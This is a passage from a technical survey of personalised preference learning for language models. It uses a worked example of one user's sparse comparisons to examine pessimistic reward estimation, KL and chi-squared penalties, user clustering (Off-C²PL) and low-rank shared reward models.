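B: 0.45 − 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.096

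A now wins, but the result is sensitive to the settings. B would win again if the penalty weight were below about 0.87, or if 1 were added to each diagonal entry of M. A weight of 1 is also a mild penalty, equal to half a standard error. A conventional one-sided 95% bound needs a weight of about 3.3, which puts A just below zero and B at −0.71. The learner would then give Ana the plain response, which scores exactly zero.

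Response A is worth 0.40 to Ana, because her true weight on detail is 0.8. If she loves humour, with a weight of 1, B is worth 0.50, and cautiously choosing A leaves her 0.10 worse off. If she dislikes it, with a weight of −1, B is worth −0.50, and greedily choosing B leaves her 0.90 worse off. B is the better choice only if her humour weight is above 0.8. If every weight between −1 and 1 was equally likely beforehand, there is a 19% chance of this after she has picked the funnier response twice.

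Given those odds, pessimism is right, but it serves some users worse than others. It protects users from bad guesses about their rarely observed preferences by mostly ignoring those preferences. A user who mainly wants humour, but whose data barely contain any, will get unfunny responses to every prompt. Because the data are fixed, the learner never gets the evidence it would need to correct this.

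### Over-optimisation and the KL penalty

The four-response example is a small case of reward over-optimisation, in which a language model's true quality first rises and then falls as training raises its estimated reward. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting. It happens because the data don't cover all the responses the language model could switch to, so training can lead it to responses that the reward model scores wrongly. With Ana's estimated weights, a unit of humour adds more than twice as much estimated reward as a unit of detail, so a language model trained on them will tell more and more jokes.

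Developers usually rely on the KL penalty to limit this drift. Zhu and colleagues see it as a rough form of pessimism, since it keeps the language model close to responses the data cover. With penalty strength τ, the best policy for an estimated reward r̂ has the form

π(a | x) ∝ π₀(a | x) · exp(r̂(x, a)/τ)

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response becomes more than exp(1/τ) times as likely as it was under the reference model π₀. A response with probability zero under π₀ keeps probability zero.

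The formula does not depend on how many comparisons support r̂. If π₀ produces A and B equally often, the tuned model produces B 56% of the time with τ = 1 and 92% with τ = 0.1. These figures would be the same if Ana had judged 2,000 pairs on humour instead of two and the estimate were still 0.9. The KL penalty measures uncertainty only to the extent that responses far from π₀ are also the ones with little data. That is plausible when π₀ produced the compared responses, but much less so for one user, because π₀ may often produce jokes while Ana's few pairs hardly ever differed in humour.

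### A stronger penalty

Huang and colleagues argue that KL is too weak even when the data do come from π₀. They replace it with the χ²-divergence, which grows with the ratio π/π₀ itself rather than with its logarithm. The reason for this choice is a short inequality. If the reward model's mean squared error on responses from π₀ is e², its average error on responses from a new policy π is at most

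e · √(E_π[π(a | x)/π₀(a | x)])

The expectation under the square root equals 1 plus twice the χ²-divergence, so penalising that divergence limits how much the reward error can grow.

The practical difference is large when τ is small. With rewards between 0 and 1 and τ = 0.1, the KL penalty allows a response to become up to 22,000 times as likely as before. Huang and colleagues propose χPO, which combines both divergences and allows a factor of at most 11. It changes one line of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They prove that χPO's gap depends only on how well π₀ covers the comparator policy. They also construct a case where DPO's gap shrinks only as 1/log n for every choice of τ, while χPO achieves 1/√n. Adding ordinary fine-tuning to DPO, as several groups had proposed, does not fix this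 problem in that case.

Their experiment used the Reddit TL;DR summaries and gave these win rates:

| Penalty strength | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the first row, which is the standard setting for DPO, the difference is within the noise. The stronger penalty mainly helps a developer who trains for longer or lets the model move further from π₀. Tuning it is also an open problem, because the best strength depends on how well the data cover the comparator, which the learner doesn't know. For Ana, χ² has the same limitation as KL, since it measures distance from π₀ without using her information matrix.

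### When greedy learning is enough

Several recent results point the other way. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that plain maximum likelihood followed by KL-regularised training is enough, with no pessimism at all. Every policy that could be optimal lies within a factor exp(1/τ) of π₀, so data that cover π₀ cover them all. For rewards between 0 and 1, the number of comparisons sufficient for a gap of ε is

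(6/τ) · exp(2/τ + 1) · C₀ · log(N/δ)/ε

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and C₀ measures how well the data cover pairs of responses from π₀. The dependence on 1/ε is better than the 1/ε² that Zhu and colleagues' bound implies, but this is partly because the target has changed. The gap now includes the KL penalty, so the learner is competing with the best regularised policy rather than with Ana's favourite response.

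The factor (6/τ) · exp(2/τ + 1) in the guarantee rises from about 120 when τ = 1 to about 79 billion when τ = 0.1. With τ = 1, however, the regularised policy can hardly personalise anything. If A is worth 0.4 to Ana, B is worth nothing and π₀ writes them equally often, even a learner that knows her exact weights gives her A only 60% of the time, compared with 98% when τ = 0.1. The guarantee is therefore weakest where personalisation would help most. Another problem is that C₀ is infinite if π₀ can write a response that is missing from the data. Wu and colleagues' experiments used τ = 1, six fixed responses and a learner that could keep collecting comparisons, so they don't test the fixed-data case.

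Pessimism removes the exponential factor, at least in simpler settings. In *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) study a learner that observes rewards directly and subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times it has seen that response to that prompt. Its gap shrinks as 1/(τn) when regularisation is strong and as 1/√n when it is weak, times terms for coverage and for the numbers of prompts and responses. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) reports a similar pattern for problems with several decisions in a row, where the greedy method has an exponential factor and a pessimistic penalty improves it.

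Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, defends greedy learning on different grounds. If the system shows only the top-ranked response, the learner only has to identify the best response and can get the other probabilities wrong. Kang proves that the expected loss then falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. A simulation with six responses fits an exponential decline better than a 1/n decline.

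The proof requires the best response to beat every other by a fixed margin under every reward function the learner might fit. A linear model with freely varying weights can't satisfy this, because moving the weights smoothly from a vector that favours A to one that favours B must produce a tie along the way. Kang's simulation doesn't satisfy it either, since its candidate reward functions include one that is zero for everything. The true reward in the simulation did have a clear winner on every prompt, because Kang searched through random problems until one did. Ana's choice between A and B is less clear, since their true values may be 0.40 and 0.50.

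*Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that greedy learning can still fail. It fails even with data from π₀ itself when τ is small and there are very many responses, each rarely seen. Some poor responses then look excellent by luck, and the greedy learner moves to them and loses a constant fraction of the achievable reward, whereas a pessimistic learner does not. This example also uses observed rewards rather than comparisons, but a small τ and a huge number of rarely seen responses describe language models fairly well.

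Liu also cites a 2021 result by Xiao and colleagues on making a single decision from fixed data without a KL penalty. Greedy, pessimistic and even optimistic rules are equally good in the worst case over all possible problems, and pessimism does better only on problems where the data cover a good response. Choosing pessimistically therefore makes sense if Ana has already seen a response she would like. That seems likely to me for most users, and the KL penalty doesn't replace pessimism unless τ is so large that little personalisation remains.

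### When the confidence set is wrong

Pessimism also relies on the ellipsoid containing the true θ. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows how pessimism can fail when its model of human error is bad. In the paper's setting, people rate responses on a scale, and their ratings preserve the true order on average but are occasionally extreme. The learner is given the approximate variability of the ratings and sets its penalty accordingly. Even when the data cover the best response well, the expected gap can stay at a constant level however many ratings arrive, because a rarely rated bad response can get an extreme rating that exceeds its penalty.

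Knowing the full shape of the noise fixes this, but nobody knows it for real people. Even with that knowledge, bias remains a problem. If raters exaggerate, so that a response worth r gets an average rating of r², the gap can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons avoid both problems because each answer is a single choice and can't take an extreme value. Pessimistic maximum likelihood then converges as Zhu and colleagues proved. But this advantage comes from assuming that comparisons are cleaner than ratings. When Ji and colleagues gave comparisons the same bias as ratings in a problem with two responses, comparisons needed more data unless the ratings were very noisy. Any consistent bias in Ana's choices would also centre the ellipsoid on the wrong vector.

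### Approximating the penalty in practice

For a linear reward with fixed features, the learner can compute the penalty directly from M. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies the idea to best-of-N sampling by ranking candidates by a lower confidence bound. The bound relies on a large-sample approximation, which is doubtful in a direction with only two comparisons.

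When the whole reward model is a neural network, there is no simple ellipsoid, so practitioners often train several reward models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine them: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Only the last two are pessimistic. The paper's own proposal is a single model that predicts a distribution over rewards. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the lowest-score rule to DPO by using the lowest reward implied by any of several trained models. Other methods build caution into training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) shows that one such method, a regulariser, is equivalent to pessimism over a confidence set when the reward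 is linear.

Ensembles can understate the uncertainty about a rarely observed preference. Suppose the developer fits five models to random resamples of Ana's 100 comparisons, each drawn with replacement. Ana chose the funnier response in both comparisons that differed in humour, so no resample contains a choice against humour. A model gives humour a clearly positive weight if its resample includes at least one of those two comparisons, and zero weight otherwise. There is a 49% chance that all five resamples include at least one, in which case even the lowest of the five scores will almost certainly favour B.

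The exact penalty has the opposite problem when there are thousands of features. One person's comparisons span only a few directions, so much of a new response's difference from the reference may lie outside them. The penalty on that part of the difference depends only on the ridge term. If that term is small, nearly every response looks too risky, and the learner keeps returning the reference response until it can use evidence from other people.

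## Pooling users with similar preferences

Ana's record contains only two choices about humour, too few to estimate her preference reliably with any method. If another user with the same tastes had judged dozens of pairs that differ in humour, the learner could use those judgements to estimate Ana's preference. But it would have to identify that user from the same limited data.

Liu and colleagues designed an algorithm for this called Off-C²PL (Offline Connection-based Clustering of Preference Learning). It appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and at the ICML conference in 2026. They assume that users fall into clusters and that everyone in a cluster has the same preference vector. The learner knows neither the clusters nor how many there are. The main results hold without item regularity, so the comparisons can be as uneven as Ana's.

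### From deleting links to adding them

Off-C²PL builds on research on bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and observes a reward. Gentile, Li and Zappella introduced the clustering of bandits in 2014. These clustering algorithms usually start with a graph that links every pair of users. As rewards come in, they delete links between users whose estimated preferences clearly differ and pool data among users who remain connected.

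Deleting links suits a system that keeps collecting data, because it eventually gathers enough evidence to remove a wrong link. A fixed dataset may not contain that evidence. *Offline Clustering of Linear Bandits* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore reverses the procedure for users who give numerical rewards. Its algorithm, Off-C²LUB, starts with no links and adds one only when there is strong evidence that two users are similar. The paper also includes a version that deletes links, Off-CLUB, for datasets with plenty of data on every user. It shares five authors with the Off-C²PL work.

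The choice between deletion and addition matters most for users with little data. If the learner can establish nothing about Ana, deletion leaves her pooled with everybody, including Ben, whose tastes are the opposite of hers, while addition pools her with no one.

### The steps of Off-C²PL

1. Fit a preference vector θ̂ᵤ to each user's own comparisons, by logistic regression with a ridge penalty.
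2. Compute a confidence radius CIᵤ around each estimate.
3. Link users u and v if ‖θ̂ᵤ − θ̂ᵥ‖ < γ̂ − α(CIᵤ + CIᵥ), where γ̂ is a threshold that the developer sets and α is at least 1.
4. Pool Ana's comparisons with those of every user who has a direct link to her, and refit.
5. Choose the policy with the highest pessimistic value, using the pooled estimate and the pooled information matrix in place of Ana's own.

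The radius is

CIᵤ = [√(λκ) + 2√(d log(1 + 4κNᵤ/(λd)) + 2 log(2U/δ))] / (κ √λ_min(Mᵤ))

Here λ is the ridge parameter, κ ≈ 0.105 is the lowest slope of σ, Nᵤ is the user's number of comparisons, U is the number of users and δ is the permitted chance of failure. The matrix Mᵤ is the user's information matrix with λ/κ added to each diagonal entry. The radius is the error bound from the audit, widened slightly so that it holds for all users at once. The smallest eigenvalue is in the denominator, so a thousand extra comparisons on detail do not shrink the radius for a user with two comparisons on humour.

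When the radii are valid, the triangle inequality implies that the distance between two users' true vectors is at most the distance between their estimates plus both radii. Any two users who pass the linking test therefore have true vectors within γ̂ of each other.

Restricting the pool to direct links preserves this guarantee. With a threshold of 0.2, the vectors of Ana's direct neighbours are all within 0.2 of hers, but a chain of eleven links could lead from Ana to Ben, whose vector is 2 away from hers.

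### Noise and bias in the bound

Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the suboptimality gap of the resulting policy is at most of order

√d · (1 + γ̂ √N_W) / √λ_min(M̃)

leaving out constants and logarithms. M̃ is the pooled information matrix, again with the ridge term. N_W is the number of pooled comparisons that come from mismatched users, meaning those whose preference vectors differ from Ana's.

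The 1 in the bracket represents noise, the error that remains because people choose partly at random. The term γ̂√N_W represents bias, the error from treating other people's preferences as Ana's. The slope of σ is at most 1/4 and a feature difference has length at most 2, so a user whose preferences are within γ̂ of Ana's chooses with a probability that differs from hers by at most γ̂/2. Over N_W comparisons, these differences produce a bias of at most γ̂√(dN_W)/2, measured in the distance that weights each direction by its information.

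Raising the threshold brings more users into the pool, which increases λ_min(M̃) and so reduces the noise, but it also adds users who differ more from Ana. If γ is the smallest distance between any two clusters and γ̂ is no larger than γ, the pool contains no mismatched users, so the bias is zero and the bound becomes √(d/λ_min(M̃)). With a threshold of zero there are no links, and the method reduces to the single-user fit of the previous section.

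For numerical rewards, *Offline Clustering of Linear Bandits* also shows that no algorithm can achieve a worst-case gap smaller than order √(d/N), where N is the total number of samples from the user's own cluster. When every user has enough data, pooling a correctly identified cluster reaches this rate up to logarithmic factors. A better way of combining the samples would therefore help little, and the remaining difficulty is finding the cluster.

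Real people are unlikely to form clusters with identical preferences. Two people who both like detailed answers will weight detail slightly differently, so γ is close to zero and the bias-free case cannot be achieved. Liu and colleagues consider this case by treating each user as a separate cluster, which makes every neighbour mismatched. Their theorem still applies, but the bound no longer approaches zero as data grows. If everyone's comparisons are balanced across d features, λ_min(M̃) is roughly N/d, and the bound levels off near dγ̂ as N grows.

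The penalty in the fifth step covers only the noise and has no term for γ̂ or N_W, so when mismatched users are in the pool, the confidence ellipsoid may not contain Ana's true vector. The theorem accounts for the resulting loss, but the learner chooses responses as if the bias were zero.

### Two possible neighbours for Ana

Ana's 100 comparisons give information of 60 on detail, 38 on formality and 2 on humour. Farah, a new user with exactly the same tastes as Ana, has made 100 comparisons with information matrix diag(20, 22, 58). Chidi, whose tastes differ slightly from Ana's, has diag(34, 33, 33). Suppose for now that the learner knows which users have matching tastes, and that the threshold is 0.2.

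The table gives the factor (1 + γ̂√N_W)/√λ_min, without √d or the ridge term. It also gives the approximate standard error of the humour weight, 2/√n, and the largest bias that a difference of 0.2 between Ana's and Chidi's humour weights could cause.

| Data used | Information on detail, formality, humour | Factor in the bound | Standard error on humour | Largest bias on humour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
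| Ana | 60, 38, 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Ana and Farah | 80, 60, 60 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Ana, Farah and Chidi | 114, 93, 93 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

Farah's data help so much because they provide a lot of information in the directions where Ana's provide little. Another 100 comparisons with the same mix as Ana's would double the information in every direction, but would lower the factor only to 0.5.

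Chidi's 100 mismatched comparisons raise the factor from 0.13 to (1 + 0.2 × 10)/√93 = 0.31, so according to the bound, the learner should leave Chidi out. But the last two columns show that including Chidi reduces the root-mean-square error on humour from 0.26 to at most √(0.21² + 0.07²) ≈ 0.22. Chidi's data would reduce that error as long as the two humour weights were within about 0.43 of each other.

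The simplified bound is misleading here because it drops the constants. With a ridge parameter of 1 and 95% confidence, the full lemma behind it gives a noise term of about 90 and a bias term of about 1.7. With those values and the ridge term restored, adding Chidi lowers the bound on the error in Ana's whole vector from 10.5 to 9.1. If the bias also had to be divided by κ, like the noise, the bound would stay at about 10.5. These bounds are all far above 2, the largest possible distance between two preference vectors, so a developer should not use them to decide whether to admit a particular user.

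### Users with thin data match nobody

The example assumed that the learner knew the matches. The constants matter even more when Off-C²PL has to find them. With three users, a ridge parameter of 1 and 95% confidence, Ana's radius is about 24.5 and Farah's is about 15.3. Even if their estimates were identical, the rule would link them only at a threshold above 39.8, but any threshold above 2 permits a match between people with opposite tastes.

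Collecting more data of the ordinary kind doesn't solve this quickly. Two users with identical estimates would each need roughly 800,000 comparisons, spread evenly over the three features, to qualify at a threshold of 0.5.

A user whose comparisons leave some direction completely empty cannot qualify at all at a meaningful threshold. In that case the smallest eigenvalue of Mᵤ is just λ/κ, and the radius simplifies to

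CIᵤ = 1 + 2√(X/(κλ)), with X = d log(1 + 4κNᵤ/(λd)) + 2 log(2U/δ)

The theorem requires λ to be no larger than X, so the radius is at least 1 + 2/√κ, or about 7.2. A threshold of 2 or less therefore cannot link this user to anyone, however much data the other person has. The same is true for nearly every user with language-model features.

Loose constants are only part of the cause. Even if the radius were a single standard error, far smaller than any proof would allow, Ana's would still be 1.41 on humour, and the learner could not certify that she is within 0.2 of anyone. She would need 400 comparisons on humour to bring that standard error down to 0.1, and Farah's 58 would then hardly matter. A rule that pools users only after proving they are similar in every direction can improve a good estimate, but it can't help a user who has almost no data in one direction.

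The rule is also stricter than it needs to be for choosing responses. Ana can't be linked to other users because there is too little data on her humour preferences, even if she uses the system only for meeting notes, where humour doesn't matter.

But relaxing the rule risks pooling users whose preferences differ. Suppose that Ana loves jokes and has a humour weight of 1, while Goran agrees with her on detail and formality but has a humour weight of −1. Goran's information matrix is the same as Farah's. The standard error of the difference between Ana's and Goran's humour estimates is at least 1.44, so a true difference of 2 could easily go unnoticed. If the learner pools their data, the estimated humour weight for both is near −0.9, with a standard error below 0.3.

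This is worse than having no estimate. Before pooling, a pessimistic learner would have avoided jokes because it was uncertain whether Ana liked them, and a few more answers from her could have changed that. After pooling, the information matrix includes 60 comparisons on humour, so the uncertainty penalty almost disappears and the learner appears to have good evidence that Ana dislikes jokes.

### Choosing the threshold

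Liu and colleagues offer three ways to set γ̂. If the developer knows the smallest gap γ between clusters, γ̂ should equal it, because that admits every user identical to Ana who has enough data, and no one else. If γ is unknown, the learner first identifies users who differ from Ana with high confidence, meaning that their estimates are further from hers than α times the sum of the two radii. The cautious policy sets γ̂ to the smallest lower bound on the distance to such a user. The permissive policy uses the smallest upper bound, which is never below γ. Liu and colleagues recommend the cautious policy where bias would do more harm, as in healthcare, and the permissive one where noise is the main problem.

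Both policies set the threshold to zero if nobody is confidently different. Farah, or anyone with similar data, would count as different from Ana only if their estimates were about 40 apart. Followed literally, either policy therefore sets the threshold to zero and leaves Ana with only her own 100 comparisons.

The two policies did reasonably well in an experiment in *Offline Clustering of Linear Bandits* that used numerical rewards, with 1,000 users and 30,000 data points, half of them for learning. The suboptimality gap was 1.50 times as large under the cautious policy as under the best threshold, and 1.22 times as large under the permissive one. For CLUB, an older deletion method, it was 2.55 times as large. In another set of tests, the researchers chose the threshold that worked best when users had equal amounts of data, then kept it for a setting with unequal amounts. A developer can't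 choose a threshold this way on real data, because finding the best one requires the true rewards.

The experimental section of the Off-C²PL preprint gives no threshold value for the main comparisons. In a separate sweep over thresholds, a well-chosen value greatly reduced the gap. The section states that very small thresholds merge unrelated users and very large ones prevent pooling, but this is backwards according to the linking rule and the preprint's own theoretical sections. The abstract of the ICML version, *Offline Preference Learning with Clustering and Active Data-Augmentation*, doesn't discuss the threshold, so anyone implementing the method should follow the inequality.

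In practice, a developer could choose the threshold γ̂ that best predicts held-out comparisons, but the theorem's guarantee would no longer apply. This would also tune the threshold mainly for common preferences, since 98 of Ana's 100 comparisons are about detail or formality, and data from a matched user like Goran would predict those very well.

### What the experiments measured

The evidence that adding links works with modest amounts of data is strongest for numerical rewards. *Offline Clustering of Linear Bandits* tested 1,000 users in ten clusters, using synthetic data and preference vectors extracted from Yelp and MovieLens ratings. With 20,000 to 100,000 data points in total, Off-C²LUB's gap was 32–33% smaller than Off-CLUB's on synthetic data, 56–59% smaller on Yelp and 41–45% smaller on MovieLens. With 200,000 points, fitting each user separately gave a gap of 0.145, while Off-C²LUB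 and Off-CLUB both had gaps near 0.00004.

Those results came from far less data than the theory requires. With 20 features of the permitted length, 1,000 users and 95% confidence, the theory implies that Off-C²LUB should not link any user with fewer than about 134,000 samples. Even the largest experiment averaged only 500 samples per user for learning. Clustering can evidently succeed with much less data than the guarantee requires, at least with ten clusters of about a hundred users each. But the guarantee can't be used to explain why clustering worked there or to predict when it will stop working.

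Liu and colleagues tested Off-C²PL on pairwise comparisons in two settings, averaging results over 20 runs. The synthetic setting had 40 users in eight clusters, with 768 features and small random differences between users in the same cluster. For the other, they used Reddit TL;DR, sampling 1,000 comparisons from each of the 42 annotators who had more than 1,000, and reported results for 40 users. In both settings, they varied the number of comparisons available for learning between 100 and 1,000 per user.

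The baselines all chose responses pessimistically and differed in whose data they used. The table shows how much smaller Off-C²PL's suboptimality gap was than each baseline's.

| Baseline | Synthetic | Reddit TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering | 88.1% | 61.5% |
| DBSCAN clustering | 89.1% | 80.1% |
| One model for everybody | 95.1% | 82.8% |
| Nearest neighbours by cosine similarity | 89.2% | 87.1% |
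| Separate model for each user | 3.39% | 86.2% |

On the synthetic data, Off-C²PL improved on separate models by only 3.39%. The preprint doesn't state how much data this comparison used, but it reports that separate models were clearly worse when data were scarce and became competitive only above 80% of the full budget, so the 3.39% gain is probably for users with close to 1,000 comparisons each. If so, pooling helped mainly the users with few comparisons. Because separate models did nearly as well as Off-C²PL, most of the large percentages in the first column measure the harm done by bad pooling. K-means was also handicapped by using about six clusters, the square root of the number of users, when the true number was eight.

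The ICML abstract reports an improvement over baselines of at least 57.5% on synthetic and real data. This is inconsistent with the 3.39% in the preprint's synthetic results. Either the experiments changed between versions or the claim covers only some of the comparisons.

Neither setting tests what happens when everybody's data lack the same direction. In the synthetic data, each feature difference comes from a normal distribution that gives every direction equal weight. A single user's matrix is still uneven, with a smallest eigenvalue of around 15 and an average of 1,000, because 1,000 comparisons are not many for 768 features. But the poorly covered directions arise by chance and differ between users. Pooling five users, the average size of a cluster, therefore raises the smallest eigenvalue to about 1,850, a 120-fold increase from five times the data. If humour were missing from everybody's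 pairs, the smallest eigenvalue would stay at zero after pooling.

The synthetic feature differences also have a length of about 28, while the theorem limits them to 2. This makes each comparison much more informative than the theory allows for, so the results can't confirm the theory's numerical predictions.

The Reddit data could contain shared gaps, but the results suggest that these gaps had little effect on the scores. Liu and colleagues used PCA to reduce the 768 features to as few as 100 and found no clear trend in performance. They infer that the discarded directions contribute little to predicting preferences. If a test gives nearly the same score without these directions, a developer can learn little from it about preferences that appear only in them.

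The reported Reddit gap also needs careful interpretation, because nobody knows the annotators' ideal policies. The researchers fitted a reward model to the full dataset and treated the policy it implied as optimal. Off-C²PL nearly matched this reference policy with about 400 comparisons per user, so its gap was close to zero. But a reference model fitted to one person has 768 weights, and the least active of these annotators made little more than 1,000 comparisons, so the model can reproduce nearly all of someone's choices, including accidental ones. Agreement with it is weaker evidence than predicting new choices correctly.

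### Matching by likelihood

The link test can fail because it compares whole vectors, including the parts that the data don't determine. A learner can instead assign each user to the group that best explains their choices. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024), by Park and colleagues, does this by learning one reward model per cluster and picking the cluster whose model gives the user's choices the highest likelihood. Park and colleagues recommend clustering when individuals have too little data for their own reward models, and they describe the same trade-off between bias and noise.

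Suppose one cluster has Farah's weights on detail and formality, 0.8 and 0.6, and another has Ben's, −0.8 and −0.6. Ana chose the more detailed response in 36 of 60 pairs and the more formal one in 20 of 38. Each choice for detail makes the first cluster more likely relative to the second by a factor of exp(0.8), and each choice against it makes the first less likely by the same factor. For formality, the factor is exp(0.6). Ana's choices are therefore exp(12 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6), or about 49,000, times as likely under the first cluster. A hundred comparisons are enough to place Ana with Farah rather than Ben, which the link test couldn't do at any useful threshold.

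The learner can then take Ana's humour weight from the cluster. This assumes that people who agree about detail and formality also tend to agree about humour, which the learner can't verify from her data. If there is one cluster for people like Farah and another for people like Goran, the learner can only use Ana's two humour choices to decide between them. She chose the funnier response both times, which makes Farah's cluster exp(2), or 7.4, times as likely if the humour weights are 1 and −1. Someone with a humour weight of 1 would still pick the less funny response both times in 7% of cases, and pick it once in 39%.

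Assigning Ana to a single cluster does not show how weak this evidence is. A mixture model instead keeps a probability for each cluster. If the two clusters are equally common, Ana's choices give Farah's cluster a probability of 88%, and the average humour weight is 0.76 instead of 1. If she had chosen the funnier response only once, the probabilities would have stayed equal and the average would have been zero.

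In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) present CODuel, which uses a mixture model for people who need not belong to distinct groups. CODuel learns the mixture from earlier users' choices and uses it as the starting estimate of each new user's preferences, which it updates after every choice. They tested it on language models playing students. Each student asked 24 questions and, for each one, compared answers in two of six teaching styles. Regret measured how much worse the displayed answers were than the best available one. On three groups of students and topics not used in development, CODuel removed 44–48% of the avoidable regret from showing random pairs. This was 54–57% of the reduction achieved by a linear model with each student's best weights chosen in hindsight.

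CODuel could choose which answers to show, which a learner with fixed data can't do, and real students may be less consistent than simulated ones. Puech and colleagues also built a negative control to check whether learning from other users does harm when those users have nothing in common. They shuffled the teaching-style labels separately for each simulated student, so that one student's choices carried no information about another's favourite style. A developer could run the same kind of check on Off-C²PL by shuffling the features separately for each user. Any benefit from pooling should then disappear, and a well-chosen threshold should leave almost all users unlinked.

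## Sharing reward features across users

People's tastes usually overlap only in part. Someone may like detail as much as Ana does but have no interest in jokes. A clustering algorithm either pools the two people's data or keeps them apart, whereas factorised reward models can use the partial overlap. In these models, every user's reward is a personal mixture of a few shared reward functions. Barreto and colleagues' linear model has this form, with 32 weights per user on features learned from other people's comparisons.

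### The factorisation and how to fit it

With k shared functions, the reward of user i is

rᵢ(x, a) = wᵢ · Aφ(x, a)

The matrix A has k rows and d columns, and each row defines one shared function of the d features. The vector wᵢ holds user i's k mixture weights, so the user's preference vector is θᵢ = Aᵀwᵢ. Stacking all the preference vectors gives a matrix of rank at most k, which is why these models are also commonly called low-rank reward models.

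With 768 features, fitting a separate model for each of 1,000 users requires 768,000 weights. With five shared functions, A has 5 × 768 = 3,840 entries and the users have 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 mixture weights, for a total of 8,840 unknowns. Ten comparisons per user give 10,000 comparisons, which is far too few for the separate models but slightly more than the number of unknowns in the shared model.

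The learner fits A and all the mixture weights together by minimising

L = −Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ(wᵢ · A zᵢⱼ)

where zᵢⱼ runs from the response that user i rejected in comparison j to the one the user chose. With A fixed, this is a small logistic regression for each user. With the mixture weights fixed, it is one large logistic regression for A. The joint problem isn't convex, because the unknowns multiply each other, so the result can depend on the starting point. It also has many equivalent solutions. Doubling A and halving every wᵢ leaves all rewards unchanged, as does any other invertible remixing of the shared functions. The data can determine the space that the functions span, but not the individual functions.

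When a new user arrives, the learner keeps A fixed, computes the k shared scores of each response, and fits only the k mixture weights. This is again ordinary logistic regression, with five unknowns instead of 768, and it requires no retraining for the other users.

### How sharing can fill Ana's gap

Suppose other users' data have established two shared reward functions, whose weights on detail, formality and humour are (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 1). Every person's humour weight in this population then equals their formality weight plus half their detail weight. Ana's mixture weights are (0.8, 0.6), so her humour weight is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.

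Ana's comparisons on detail and formality now also provide information about humour. The information matrix for her mixture weights is AMAᵀ, which has 60.5 and 40 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. With v = (0.5, 1), the standard error of her humour weight is 2√(vᵀ(AMAᵀ)⁻¹v) ≈ 0.34, down from 1.41 when only her two comparisons on humour counted.

Refitting Ana's 100 choices this way, without a ridge penalty, gives mixture weights of about (0.43, 0.19) and a humour weight of 0.41. The response that adds half a unit of humour then has an estimated reward of 0.20. Under the conventional 95% penalty from the single-user fit, its pessimistic score rises from −0.71 to −0.08. A pessimistic learner still prefers the plain response, but now by a small margin.

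The improvement depends on the two functions being right for Ana. Goran agrees with her on detail and formality but has a humour weight of −1, so he doesn't fit the pattern. If he makes the same choices as Ana on those two features and picks the less funny response both times, his fitted humour weight is still positive, at 0.17, with a standard error of about 0.34. Adding a third shared function for humour alone would let the model represent Goran. But each person's humour weight would then depend on their own two comparisons, and the standard error would return to 1.41. Choosing k therefore involves the same trade-off between bias and noise as choosing the clustering threshold.

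### Early guarantees

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park and colleagues, 2024) analysed both this approach and the clustering method described earlier. The algorithm fits the shared functions and mixture weights jointly, builds a confidence set around the fit and chooses each user's policy pessimistically. For a new user, it keeps the shared functions, then builds a confidence set and chooses a policy in the same way.

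The guarantee needs four assumptions besides coverage. The true rewards must have the factorised form. Any two sets of shared functions that give nearly the same rewards must be nearly the same up to a rotation. There must be enough sampled pairs for the covariance of their feature differences to be within 10% of its true value, which for linear functions takes a number of pairs of order d. Finally, users must be diverse:

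σₖ²(W) ≥ c · N/k

Here W is the matrix of all N users' mixture weights, σₖ is its k-th largest singular value and c is a constant. If the mixture vectors have length about 1, the squares of the k singular values add up to about N, so an equal split would give each direction N/k. The assumption is that even the direction users care about least has a fair fraction of N/k.

For linear functions, leaving out constants, logarithms and factors for the slope of σ, the suboptimality gap is then at most of order

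C · √(k²(d + N)/(Nn) + k/n)

where n is the number of comparisons per user and C is the concentrability coefficient. The first term is the cost of learning the shared functions, and the second is the cost of learning one user's mixture. With 1,000 users, 768 features and five functions, the two terms add up to about 49/n. The corresponding figure for a separate fit is 768/n, so sharing makes the bound about four times smaller.

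Park and colleagues also prove that no method can have a worst-case gap below order C√(k/n). Other people's comparisons can't remove the noise in a user's own mixture weights, however many people take part.

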